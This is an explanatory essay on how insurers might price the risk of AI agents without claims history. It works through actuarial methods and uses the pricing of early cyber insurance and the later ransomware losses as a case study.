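# Pricing the risk of AI agents before loss data exist: what early cyber insurance shows

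## What does an insurer need to know to set a price?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and acts through software tools, with little or no human approval. Its mistakes can cost its owner money or give a customer grounds to sue. Companies usually pass on such costs by buying insurance. The insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay for certain losses over a set period, usually a year. Insurers normally work out the premium from claims on earlier policies of the same sort. They have hardly any such claims for AI agents, just as they had hardly any when they began to sell cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failure.

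Suppose an online retailer wants a year's cover for an AI agent that answers complaints and issues refunds by itself. The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, would be $1 million, and no policy like it has ever paid a claim. The insurer must set a price before it knows what the policy will cost. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a training text for actuaries, contrasts this with selling a can of soup, where the seller knows the cost in advance. It adds that past losses matter to a price only as evidence about future ones, because a premium isn't meant to recoup what the insurer has already paid out.

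### Building a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is frequency times severity. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, the amount of activity a policy covers. Exposure is measured here in policy-years, and one policy-year is one policy in force for one year. Severity is the average size of a claim. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), calculates the expected loss for a hypothetical set of 10,000 cyber policies. Each year 2% of the policyholders suffer a contained incident that costs $250,000 on average, so the expected loss is $5,000 per policy. The average premium is $15,000.

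The difference is the loading. Part of it is a risk loading, a margin against losses that come in above their average, and underwriters tend to raise it when they distrust their own figures. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, describe it as the addition that saves an insurer from ruin in the long run. The remainder goes on expenses and profit. Since brokers' commissions and profit targets are usually percentages of the premium itself, the insurer has to solve for the premium. Let E be the expected loss, R the risk loading and s the share of the premium that goes on expenses and profit. Then P = E + R + sP, which rearranges to

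P = (E + R) / (1 − s)

*Premium Foundations*, from Open Actuarial Textbooks, derives a formula of the same form, with fixed costs such as salaries in place of R. The example below leaves out fixed costs.

Suppose the retailer's underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, guesses that an agent of this type will cause one $1 million loss in every 500 policy-years. The frequency is then 0.2% a year, and E is $2,000. A risk loading of 30% adds $600. If expenses take 25% of the premium and profit takes 10%, the premium is $2,600 / 0.65, or $4,000. The insurer knows the limit from the contract and the expense share from its own accounts, but the 0.2% is a guess, and the premium changes in proportion to it.

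An insurer with some years of claims data can correct such a guess by comparing its loss ratio (claims costs divided by premiums over a period) with the share of premiums meant to cover claims. In the textbook's example, losses and the cost of settling them take 65% of premiums and fixed expenses take another 6.5%, but only 65% is available after other expenses and profit. Dividing 71.5 by 65 gives 1.10, so prices should rise by 10%. For a year without claims, the same calculation gives 0.10, a price cut of 90%. An insurer that made this cut would be treating one year without claims as proof that the risk had almost disappeared.

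### Five hundred clean years

After n policy-years without a claim, the upper 95% confidence bound on the yearly claim frequency is close to 3/n. If the true frequency is p and policy-years are independent, the chance of no claims in n policy-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. At any higher frequency, a record with no claims would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, provided the series had more than 30 patients.

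An insurer with 500 claim-free policy-years still cannot rule out a claim frequency as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. With a $1 million loss per claim, the expected loss would be $6,000 a year, three times the underwriter's figure, and the premium formula would give $12,000. The insurer would need 1,500 claim-free policy-years to lower that bound to the underwriter's initial 0.2%.

An insurer that priced on the upper bound would probably charge far too much, because the bound is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks a medical example. A contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had reacted. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve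 times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, an estimate made before the data come in. Their prior centres on the old agent's 0.15% and allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their best estimate is 0.022%.

A "noninformative" prior, one meant to express no opinion, does not avoid the choice when nothing has gone wrong yet. Winkler and colleagues found that respectable priors of this type put the 95% limit for the new agent anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. They also describe a case in which a cautious input made the danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder; using the paper's best estimate of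 that rate gives 5.3%. An insurer does better to put its best estimate into E and its caution into R, where a colleague can see how much caution was added.

### How much weight the record gets

Actuaries combine a record with a prior by credibility weighting. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the basic formula:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z lies between 0 and 1. In the most useful version, Z = n / (n + K), where n is the number of observations and K is the random variation in one risk's results divided by the variation in true averages between risks. K is also the number of observations at which the record and the prior count equally. It is large when chance variation is much greater than the real differences between risks. Mahler and Dean illustrate this with a bag of four-, six- and eight-sided dice. A friend picks one, rolls it and reports the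 results, and you have to predict its next roll. Here K is about 4.8, so a single roll gets a weight of 17%, ten rolls get 68% and a hundred get 95%.

Insurance claims are much rarer than rolls of a die, so K is larger. Suppose claims arrive at random at a steady rate, and the underwriter believes the true rates for different types of agent have an average of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2%. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from Open Actuarial Textbooks, shows that K for such claims is the average rate divided by the variance of the rates, which here is 0.002 / 0.000004, or 500. After 500 policy-years without a claim from one type of agent, Z is one half. The estimate is then half of zero plus half of 0.2%, or 0.1%, and the premium falls from $4,000 to $2,000. A more pessimistic colleague with the same K but a prior of 1% estimates 0.5% and charges $10,000.

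| Policy-years without a claim | Upper bound (3/n) | Z, if K = 500 | Premium, prior of 0.2% | Premium, prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 50 | 6% | 9% | $3,636 | $18,182 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 50% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 91% | $364 | $1,818 |

The pessimist's premium is five times the other underwriter's in every row. A clean record contributes Z times zero, so each estimate is a fraction of the prior, and the ratio between the two stays the same however long they go without a claim. One claim in the 500 years would narrow it to three to one. Actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement as well, according to Open Actuarial Textbooks, and with a new product they have little alternative, because nobody has the claims data to measure how much one type of agent differs from another.

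Under an older convention, insurers give a record full weight once it contains enough claims. A common standard, according to Mahler and Dean, is 1,082 claims, enough to put the observed frequency within 5% of the true one nine times in ten. At one claim per 500 policy-years, that takes 541,000 policy-years, and more if claims vary widely in size and the insurer also wants a reliable average. A new line of insurance will therefore rely on its prior for a long time, so it matters where the prior comes from and whether the people who supply it have any reason to be right.

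### When past claims are a guide

Past claims predict future ones only if the risk stays much the same, there are many similar policyholders, and their losses are largely independent. The 3/n bound and the credibility formula assume all three conditions. Awiszus and colleagues find that cyber insurance falls short of all three because claims data are scarce and coarse, the threats keep changing, and one incident can strike several policyholders at once.

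Stability is likely to be a problem for agents. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, observe that software is easier to revise than hardware, so products have short lives and actuaries have less time to collect data on each one. If a developer replaces the model that drives the retailer's agent, some of those 500 clean years belong to a different product, and no formula determines how many still count. Similarity is doubtful as well. An agent that issues refunds and one that rewrites a bank's code may have little in common beyond the name, and pooling them to enlarge the sample makes the average less relevant to either.

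Data can also mislead an insurer because of who chooses to buy. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from better ones. The retailer has watched its agent work for months, and the insurer has not. If the agent has been issuing odd refunds, the retailer has more reason to want the policy. In an example from The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, the expected cost is $10 per $1,000 of cover across a whole population, but $20 among the people who choose to buy. A price based on the whole population would bring in half of what the insurer needs. Insurers respond with inspections, such as medical examinations or sprinkler checks. Because some information stays hidden, they also set rates high, which drives away the ordinary risks they most want to keep.

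Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or to attract more harm, because a loss is insured. Once insured, the retailer may stop asking staff to approve large refunds. A frequency measured before the policy began, however accurately, would then be too low for the policy year. The usual remedy is to leave the policyholder with part of the loss, for instance through a deductible, the initial amount that the policyholder must bear. Fire insurers similarly paid for only the direct damage, or a portion of it, a century ago and left the owner to bear the cost of interrupted business.

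### Risk and uncertainty

That last example comes from the economist Frank Knight, who is usually cited when someone calls a new hazard uninsurable. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with deaths. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to form a group. But an earlier chapter allows for every gradation between the two, and Knight doubted that any case was so strange as to leave no basis for comparison. The retailer's agent falls between the two because it has no claims history, but human clerks have issued wrong refunds for a long time.

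Gen Re takes the stricter view of the largest AI and cyber events. It argues that no record exists from which to estimate their probability, so any figure a model produces rests on an assumption. It therefore recommends that insurers control these losses through policy wording, because a limit holds whatever the probability turns out to be. This is sound advice for capping losses, but it doesn't help an insurer set a price. With the limit fixed at $1 million, the retailer's insurer must still choose between charging $4,000 and $12,000.

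Insurers do make such choices, as Knight knew. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had covered businesses against the postponement of a coronation and guaranteed the weather in places with no weather records. Knight called this "almost pure guesswork" but thought it could be profitable if the guesses were competent and conservative. LeRoy and Singell (1987) argue in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* that he used "uncertainty" for risks that people cannot insure, because adverse selection or moral hazard has made the market for such cover break down. Knight's own definition better fits the traditional reading, that uncertainty means the probabilities are missing. But he says uniqueness alone does not explain why insurers will not cover ordinary business decisions, and he attributes much of their refusal to moral hazard. For the retailer's agent, this makes the lack of past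 claims a smaller obstacle than what the retailer knows about the agent that the insurer doesn't, and how the retailer will behave once insured.

Knight's defence of guesswork also relied on gains from one venture offsetting losses from another. A postponed coronation is unrelated to rain at a garden party, so an underwriter who misjudges one risk may still profit from the other. Insuring a hundred retailers whose agents all run on the same model offers much less of that protection, because one flaw in the model could cause losses at many of them.

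## How did the first cyber insurers set prices without claims?

Ty Sagalow, who worked in underwriting and product development at the American insurer AIG for 25 years, helped price an early cyber policy by treating a denial-of-service attack like a fire. In such an attack, someone floods a website with traffic until customers cannot reach it. AIG wanted to cover the income a business lost while its site was unreachable. It had no claims from these attacks, but insurers already knew how to settle claims for income lost after a fire.

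Woods and Wolff's *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* quotes Sagalow's account of the method from a podcast interview, Wright's *Ty Sagalow on the Making of Lemonade*. AIG assumed that a customer could prove its lost income after an attack just as it would after a fire. It then had to decide how long an attack would last and how often one would happen. Sagalow and colleagues asked a number of chief technology officers and chief information officers how attacks would compare with fires on both points. They based their assumption, which Sagalow called "a complete guess," on the answers.

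The expected annual loss in this method is the number of attacks a year, times the days of disruption per attack, times the income lost per day. Suppose an online shop loses $50,000 for each day it is offline, and the underwriter assumes one attack every 20 years, with two days of disruption. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If attacks are in fact twice as frequent and the disruption lasts twice as long, it is $20,000, because the two errors multiply. AIG could check the daily income against a customer's accounts, but the other two numbers were opinions.

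The comparison with fire was useful for measuring a loss, because an accountant can work out a day's missing sales whatever closed the shop. It was a poor basis for estimating how often losses would happen, because most fires are accidents, whereas an attacker picks a target and can attack it again the following week. AIG also could not have learned from fire that attackers might find something more profitable to do than block websites.

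The policy still made money. Around the turn of the century, AIG reportedly had $100 million in sales at a loss ratio of 11%. If AIG had meant 65% of premiums to pay for claims, as in the textbook example above, the usual correction would be to multiply its prices by 11/65, a cut of 83%. But the record was too short to show whether AIG was charging about six times what it needed to or just hadn't had a bad year yet.

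### Forecasting the wrong loss

Insurers disagreed about which risks they were pricing. At Chubb, another large American insurer, Leib Dodell expected most claims to come from what companies published on the Internet, such as libel, while Sagalow expected most to come from denial-of-service attacks. Emily Freeman and colleagues at the broker Marsh designed a policy for downtime caused by hacking, fraud and viruses, with some cover for liability and loss of privacy. An insurer that prepared for libel suits would have hired different experts and asked applicants different questions from one that prepared for denial-of-service attacks.

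Neither Chubb's forecast nor AIG's came true, according to Woods and Wolff. From about 2007 to 2017, the main source of claims was the theft of personal data, and much of the cost came from new laws. California passed a law in 2002 that required businesses to tell people when their data had been exposed, and more than half the states had similar laws by 2007. An underwriter in 1998 could not have estimated the cost of these notices by comparing cyber risk with fire, because no law yet required them.

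Chubb and AIG still became the largest and fifth-largest American cyber insurers. Their forecasts did them little harm because they had sold few policies, and an insurer can change the wording and price of a one-year policy at renewal.

### Small limits and expensive inspections

The earliest products came from partnerships between insurers and technology companies. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan list these products and their maximum payouts in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*.

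| Year | Seller | Arrangement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | International Computer Security Association (ICSA) | Guarantee attached to its own security service | $20,000 per incident, $250,000 a year |
| 1998 | Cigna, Cisco and NetSolve | Customer had to buy a security assessment and monitoring | $10 million |
| 1998 | IBM and Sedgwick | Technology company with an insurance firm | $5 million to $15 million |
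| 2000 | Counterpane and Lloyd's | Security company with the London market | $1 million to $10 million |
| 2000 | AIG | Broader cover, including claims by third parties | $25 million |

Almost all of these policies, apart from AIG's, covered only the customer's own losses, so insurers did not have to estimate the cost of lawsuits, which is hard to predict. By about 2005 insurers charged $5,000 to $60,000 per $1 million of cover, depending on the business and how much the policy included. They relied on inspections to decide where in that range an applicant belonged.

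Applicants first filled in a form, which in some cases had about 250 questions. The questions covered the applicant's technology budget, virus protection, outsourcing and number of website visitors. Applicants also had to attach their written security policy, the results of any intrusion test, audited accounts and the résumés of senior officers. Inspectors then checked where the company kept its equipment, how it hired staff and how its network was laid out, and scanned the network for weaknesses. The insurer Hiscox also assessed its customers' Internet service providers. The broker InsureTrust had its auditors test a client's network and then tell the client how to rebuild it.

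These assessments only partly solved the problem of adverse selection, though Majuca and colleagues argue that they solved it because a careless applicant could no longer pass for a careful one. Without any claims data, an inspector can find an open firewall and rank two applicants with some confidence. But to turn that ranking into a price, an insurer needs claims data to know how much a closed firewall reduces losses. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers that the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified. The discount was accurate only if certified customers cost about a quarter less to insure, and AIG had started out with no claims to check it against.

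Inspection was also too expensive for most customers. Marsh's assessment cost $25,000, and one for the company AlphaTrust cost about $20,000. These sums equaled four or five years of premiums for a firm that paid $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best-performing companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses, or $1,500 on a $5,000 policy. AIG therefore divided its checks into three stages: an online application, a remote evaluation and a physical inspection.

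Insurers also protected themselves through policy wording. Lloyd's e-Comprehensive policy required customers to keep their security at least as good as it was on the policy's first day. The three policies that Majuca and colleagues compared all excluded losses from failing to make backups and from power or telecommunications failures. An insurer that excludes an event doesn't have to estimate how often it happens, but the customer bears the loss.

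### Where the filed prices came from

Much of what outsiders know about later prices comes from regulatory filings in the United States. An insurer that sells in a state's "admitted" market must give the state its policy wording, application form and rate schedule, which is the table of base prices and multipliers it uses to calculate premiums. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it had set its prices.

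In many of these explanations, insurers first admitted that cyber insurance was new and that they had no credible data of their own. The insurers then cited five kinds of source: outside data, estimates or guesses, competitors' prices, their underwriters' experience, and other lines of insurance. Insurers can also sell in a "nonadmitted" market, where they avoid some of these rules, so the filings cover only some cyber policies.

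Outside data supported a price best, because a regulator could look up the source. One insurer took its incident frequencies from a 2011 survey of computer crime and a joint survey by the research firm Ponemon Institute and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. It estimated the cost of restoring data and systems from survey answers and published prices for computer repairs. The repair prices were probably reliable, but the frequencies were less so, because companies that answer a survey may differ from companies that buy insurance, and an incident in a survey may not lead to a claim. Average costs could also mislead. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, cites a widely quoted average of $15 million for cyber crime at an American company. A loss of that size was unlikely at the small and medium-sized firms that one Milliman client wanted to insure for premiums under $10,000 a year.

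Other insurers looked at what their rivals charged. One wrote that it had based its rates on those of its main competitors and on its own judgement. People in the industry told Romanosky and colleagues that this was common and appropriate. A new insurer can learn from rivals' prices what customers will pay, and if the rivals formed their views separately, the average of their guesses should be more accurate than a single guess. But the insurer cannot tell from a price whether the rival had good grounds for it, and if every company copies the others, their prices will agree closely and may all be wrong. Milliman adds that the products differed so much in what they covered that it was hard to compare one filing with another.

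Several insurers cited their staff's experience. One noted that its underwriters had over 40 years of combined experience in cyber and related insurance. Such a total can be misleading, since five underwriters who worked through the same eight years have seen only eight years of events. Experience is more useful for judging a particular applicant. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, held a focus group with 12 practitioners, one of whom said that "the unquantifiable stuff is at least as important as the quantifiable stuff". The example was an interview with an applicant's head of security, in which an underwriter can hear whether the answers are rigorous and up to date. An underwriter may learn from such a meeting that one company is better run than another, but not whether either will have a loss once in ten years or once in a hundred.

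The remaining method was to borrow figures from an established kind of insurance. One insurer priced cyber claims using ten years of trends in fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, such as pension trustees. It chose that line because the limits were similar and it expected claims to develop similarly. Another took its prices for higher limits from professional liability insurance. Borrowing is reasonable for lawsuits, since lawyers charge much the same whether the client lost a file or gave bad advice. It is much less reasonable for trends, because a pension trustee's mistakes have no connection with the methods hackers will use next year.

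Some filings cited no source. One insurer set its deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level". Another reported no claims in three years, which, as shown earlier, does little to correct a bad guess.

### How a rate schedule works

Romanosky and colleagues found 69 distinct rate schedules and sorted them by how much information about the customer each one used. Nineteen had a flat rate, although four of these made some allowance for hazard type. Eleven started with a base rate, usually set by the customer's revenue or assets, and multiplied it by factors such as industry and coverage limit. The other 39 did the same but also adjusted the price for the customer's security.

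Insurers mostly used flat rates for small businesses. Slides from a talk by Romanosky and colleagues show how one such rate was calculated. The insurer assumed that 0.20% of customers would suffer a computer attack each year at an average cost of $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It added a loading of 35% of the premium, so the price was $99.60 / 0.65, or $153. This is the premium formula given earlier, with no separate risk loading. The method costs little to run and is easy to check. Careful and careless firms pay the same price, which encourages adverse selection, but a $153 premium is too small to cover the cost of an inspection.

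A base rate takes more account of the customer. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, work through an example for a retailer with revenue of $50 million that wants a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible:

| Item | Amount or factor |
|---|---|
| Base rate for revenue of $50 million to $100 million | $5,225 |
| Deductible of $25,000 | × 0.95 |
| Limit of $1 million | × 1 |
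| Hazard class 2 (keeps customers' account numbers but not their Social Security numbers) | × 1 |
| Premium | $4,964 |

The factors come from Hartford Steam Boiler's *HSB Total Cyber Rate and Rule Manual* (2015). Under the manual's rules, a retailer with revenue of exactly $50 million falls in the lower band, where the base rate is $3,502 and the premium would be $3,327. One more dollar of revenue would move the retailer into the next band and raise its premium by 49%, even though its risk would be almost unchanged. Pricing by revenue band creates jumps like this at the boundaries.

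The $4,964 covers only responding to a data breach and helping people whose identities have been stolen. Hartford Steam Boiler priced its other covers separately. With the same limit and deductible, the lowest available sublimits and no adjustment for security, the retailer would pay $11,823 for computer attacks and extortion, $5,661 for lawsuits over lost data, and $9,292 for network security and electronic media liability. The whole package comes to $31,739.

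Some of the inputs are facts. The retailer's revenue is in its accounts, the limit and deductible are in the contract, and the manual shows that a broker's commission takes 15% of the base premium. The hazard classes follow a sensible principle, that a company with more sensitive data has more to lose, but that principle doesn't determine the size of the factors. Municipalities pay 5.37 times the class 2 rate. Hospitals and nursing homes pay 10.74 times, exactly twice as much, which looks more like something the insurer decided than something it measured. All else equal, a hospital would pay $53,311 for the cover that costs the retailer $4,964.

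A company with revenue just over $50 million pays 2.73 times as much as one in the smallest revenue band, and this ratio is the same for all four groups of cover. The discount for a larger deductible is also the same for all four. Claims data on breached records, extortion and libel would be very unlikely to produce the same ratios for every group, so Hartford Steam Boiler probably made one assumption about company size and one about deductibles, and applied both to all four groups.

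The factors for higher limits required the most knowledge about losses, but insurers had the least evidence for them. For breach response, raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplies the insurer's maximum loss by ten but the premium by only 2.26. This is a fair price if losses above $1 million are rare enough. An insurer with few claims of any size has not seen enough large losses to know how rare they are.

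The underwriter's judgement affected the price most at the last step. For each cover, the underwriter could raise or lower the price by up to 10% on each of 15 points, including encryption, staff, security testing and past incidents. Hartford Steam Boiler multiplied these adjustments together and kept the result between 0.35 and 3.5. The retailer's price of $4,964 could therefore become anything from $1,737 to $17,373. Woods and colleagues leave this step out of their example, although it can change the price more than the limit and the deductible combined.

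Another insurer, in California, based one of its adjustments on whether the customer had a written security policy and whether it kept the policy current and reviewed it at least once a year. Customers that answered yes to both questions got a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, and those that answered no to both got 1.10 to 1.20. Rules like this make underwriters more consistent with each other, but they don't establish that companies with a written policy have fewer losses. At a conference of the FTC (2018), the American consumer protection agency, Romanosky said that insurers often rated such characteristics simply as high, medium or low, and that there was "still a lot of guessing".

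### Shorter forms

An insurer can adjust a price only for what it has asked about. Romanosky and colleagues collected 34 different application forms, which covered 118 topics. The longest form had almost 70 questions and the median had 26, far fewer than the 250 on some of the early forms. Most insurers asked mainly about the kind of personal data a company held and the number of records, which suited a period when data breaches caused most claims. Few asked much about the company's computer systems, and only one asked how much it spent on security. Insurers that asked about security policies mostly asked whether the company had one, not what it contained.

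Competition helped to shorten the forms. As more insurers began to sell cyber cover, the market became soft, with low prices and generous terms. Customers favoured insurers with short forms and few requirements, which Woods and Wolff describe as a race to the bottom. Practitioners in the focus group held by Nurse and colleagues said that small firms saw detailed scrutiny as a reason not to buy, and that insurers had too many potential small customers to assess each one closely. They also said that a question could mislead. For example, a company that tests its defences more than once a quarter may have to answer no when asked whether it tests them every quarter.

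A questionnaire cost almost nothing and still let insurers distinguish a hospital from a builder, but they could not use it to detect false or mistaken answers. They also learned little from it about changes after the policy began. For example, underwriters in the focus group said they heard only in general terms when a client moved to a new computing provider.

### What regulators could check

State laws require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last condition means that differences in price must reflect differences in risk. A regulator needs some estimate of losses to apply any of these conditions. Milliman describes a European cyber reinsurer that brought a product for small and medium-sized businesses to the United States. The reinsurer had based its rates on reinsurance prices, which followed the competition. Most of the state insurance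 departments rejected the filing because it lacked actuarial support.

Milliman then combined the client's reinsurance data with public data on similar businesses to estimate frequencies and severities that supported the rates the client had originally filed. Every state approved those rates. Regulators had made the insurer justify its rates, and the justification may have been sound, but the analysts already knew which rates they had to support.

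Data this loose left analysts a lot of room for judgement. In another case, Milliman helped a hospital system estimate its cyber losses. Several sources put the chance of an attack on a healthcare organisation at about 25% a year, but the share of attacks that caused a loss was much harder to estimate. If one in ten did, the frequency of losses would be 2.5% a year. If one in two did, it would be 12.5%, and the expected loss would be five times higher. Public data alone were not enough to tell which was nearer the truth.

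Regulators sometimes approved a price and asked for evidence later. One told an insurer to keep separate statistics on its cyber claims, review them every year and file new rates when the data justified them. That was probably the most useful thing a regulator could do at this stage, because it made the first price provisional and had the insurer collect the data needed to correct it.

### Why insurers could afford to guess

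Early insurers also saw a cyber policy as a way to collect claims data, and low coverage limits kept down the cost of collecting it. If ICSA had sold its guarantee to 100 customers, the most it could have lost in a year would have been $25 million, however badly it misjudged the risk. A large insurer with many other lines of business could absorb a mistake on a small cyber portfolio. Later, the absence of claims made insurers more confident, and prices did not prove too low until ransomware spread after 2018.

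But low limits also slowed insurers' learning. Insurance Services Office (2017), which pools claims data for American insurers, warned that most cyber databases were small because most businesses had no cyber insurance. Limits for small firms were often as low as $50,000. When a policy pays at most $50,000, the payment is the same whether the customer lost $60,000 or $6 million. Insurers can learn from such payments how often small firms claim, but they learn little about the large losses that matter most for the price of a high limit. The data also didn't help them price new types of cover.

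Large companies wanted far more protection than this. After the big data breaches of the late 2000s, some asked for limits of $50 million or more, and insurers stacked policies into a "tower" to provide them. One insurer might pay the first $10 million above the deductible, another the next slice, and so on. By the time of its data breach in 2013, the retailer Target had assembled $100 million of cover this way, and some insurers had refused to sell it more. The largest towers had reached $300 million to $350 million, but by 2014 businesses could often get no more than about $250 million.

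A tower limits what any one insurer can lose from a single customer, but it adds no information about the risk. Woods and colleagues found in the California filings that insurers tended to price the upper layers as a percentage of the policy underneath. If the insurer at the bottom guessed too low, those above it would probably charge too little too.

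## Why did cyber prices prove too low when ransomware spread?

In 2018 the median loss ratio on American cyber insurance was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally, according to figures from the broker Aon that Woods and Wolff cite. Over the next three years, four of the largest cyber insurers each had at least one year in which claims exceeded premiums. The main cause was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them.

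An insurer that sets aside 65% of its premiums for claims would normally respond to a 35% loss ratio by cutting prices by 46%. Cyber insurers mostly responded by trying to sell more policies. New companies also entered, and the market stayed soft. Woods and Wolff found that prices changed fairly little between 2014 and 2018, so insurers must have done much of their competing on terms, by offering broader cover and asking less of their customers.

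In Insurance Journal's *Cyber Underwriting Changes* (2021), Brad Gow, who led cyber products at the insurer Sompo International, said that many underwriting teams had "seen nothing but a soft market" and were trying to gain market share. In the same article, Annamaria Landaverde of the reinsurer Munich Re said the market had been approaching "almost zero-question underwriting" even for fairly large customers.

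### A record of stolen data

The 35% was a fair measure of what data breaches had cost insurers. Data thieves need victims with data worth selling, and the cost of a breach tends to grow with the number of records stolen. Thieves took 45.6 million card numbers from the retailer TJX in 2006 and more than 100 million from the payment company Heartland in 2008. Large firms were the most likely victims because they hold the most records.

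Insurers built their product around these losses, including the services they offered and the questions they asked about records. Some found that involving a lawyer early was the best way to limit the cost of lawsuits after a breach, so they had customers call one first. Woods and Wolff consider this a rational response to the claims of the time.

A ransomware gang can extort any firm that depends on its computers. A factory with few customers on file would have looked like a small risk on an application form about customer records, yet it could lose weeks of production. The gangs attacked firms of every size and industry, and the victims themselves bore the lost income, repair costs and ransoms. Many policies already covered such losses at prices set when most claims came from stolen data, so insurers had to pay without having decided to take on a new risk.

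### How far claims had to grow

Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 for a policy and expects $3,500 in claims, a loss ratio of 35%. Claims would have to reach 2.9 times the expected amount to use up the premium. Smaller increases in frequency and severity can together do this because their effects multiply. If attacks become 1.7 times as common and each costs 1.7 times as much, the loss ratio rises to 101%.

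The insurer also has expenses, so it loses money well before that. If expenses take 25% of the premium, it breaks even at a loss ratio of 75%, which it reaches once claims have grown to 2.1 times their original level. At a loss ratio of 100%, it would have to raise its price by 54% to get back to 65%, and by 186% to get back to 35%.

Loss ratios at the large insurers rose by about this much. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, publishes these ratios by insurer, and Woods and Wolff list them for the biggest companies. The first row below is the median of their list, which has 14 or 15 insurers each year.

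| Loss ratio | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of large insurers | 25% | 33% | 57% | 73% | 51% |
| AIG | 36.1% | 55.4% | 100.6% | 130.6% | 47.6% |
| Chubb | 28.6% | 27.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Beazley | 7.8% | 22.0% | 47.9% | 38.7% | 19.6% |
| Hartford Fire | 16.4% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| Liberty Mutual | 63.2% | 38.9% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 95.2% |

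Woods and Wolff's own medians are slightly further apart, at 23.4% for 2018 and 76.9% for 2021. The peak year depends on the series. The rating agency Fitch, whose figures cover a smaller volume of premiums, put the average at 72% in 2020 and 65% in 2021, according to Axios' *Rising cyber insurance premiums haven't scared away most companies*.

If AIG had planned to spend 65% of its premiums on claims, it spent twice that share in 2021. Liberty Mutual's loss ratio was low in its competitors' two worst years, then reached 95.2% when most of them were recovering.

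### Price or volume?

American insurers collected 75.3% more in cyber premiums in 2021 than in 2020. Total premiums can grow because customers pay more or because there are more customers, and NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* includes the policy counts needed to distinguish the two. The figures below cover insurers based in the United States, and the last column is premiums divided by policies.

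| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

The number of policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, so that year's growth in total premiums came entirely from higher prices. The average premium rose by 88% in one year and by 171% over two years.

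The average premium is an imperfect measure of price, because the cover a policy provides can change too. A rate is the price of a given amount of cover. Insurers were cutting cover in 2021 and 2022, so one would expect rates to rise faster than the average premium. According to the trade magazine PropertyCasualty360, some market reports put the compounded rate increase over those two years at more than 250%.

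The average premium also depends on which policies people buy. By 2024 more than half of all cyber policies were endorsements, small additions to other business policies, but they brought in only 4% of premiums. Selling more endorsements lowers the average premium even if no insurer cuts its prices.

### The correction

Insurers were slow to raise prices. Sompo had its first multimillion-dollar ransomware loss in the second quarter of 2019. Attacks increased over the following months, but Gow said that Sompo, like the rest of the market, took "a wait-and-see attitude" because cyber had always made money. At most, insurers asked for single-digit increases at renewal. Landaverde put the increases at about 20% by the end of 2020 and more than 30% in 2021, while Gow put them at 30% to 50% in mid-2021. In the example above, increases of 30% to 50% would lower a loss ratio of 100% to between 77%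 and 67%.

A new price also takes time to reach every customer. An insurer can usually change a one-year policy only at renewal, so a customer that renewed in July 2021 had paid the old price for the first half of the year. If renewals are spread evenly, an increase that begins on 1 January applies to only half of that year's cover. This helps explain why AIG and Chubb had their worst year in 2021, when prices were already rising fast.

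Gow doubted that raising prices would be enough. He described cases in which a customer that paid $23,000 had a $2 million loss three weeks into the policy, and said that raising the premium another 10% or 15% would not solve the problem. One such loss doesn't prove that the price was too low. If 65% of the premium is available for claims, premiums of $23,000 cover one $2 million loss in every 134 policy-years. The price is too low if such losses are more frequent than that, and Gow said there had been many.

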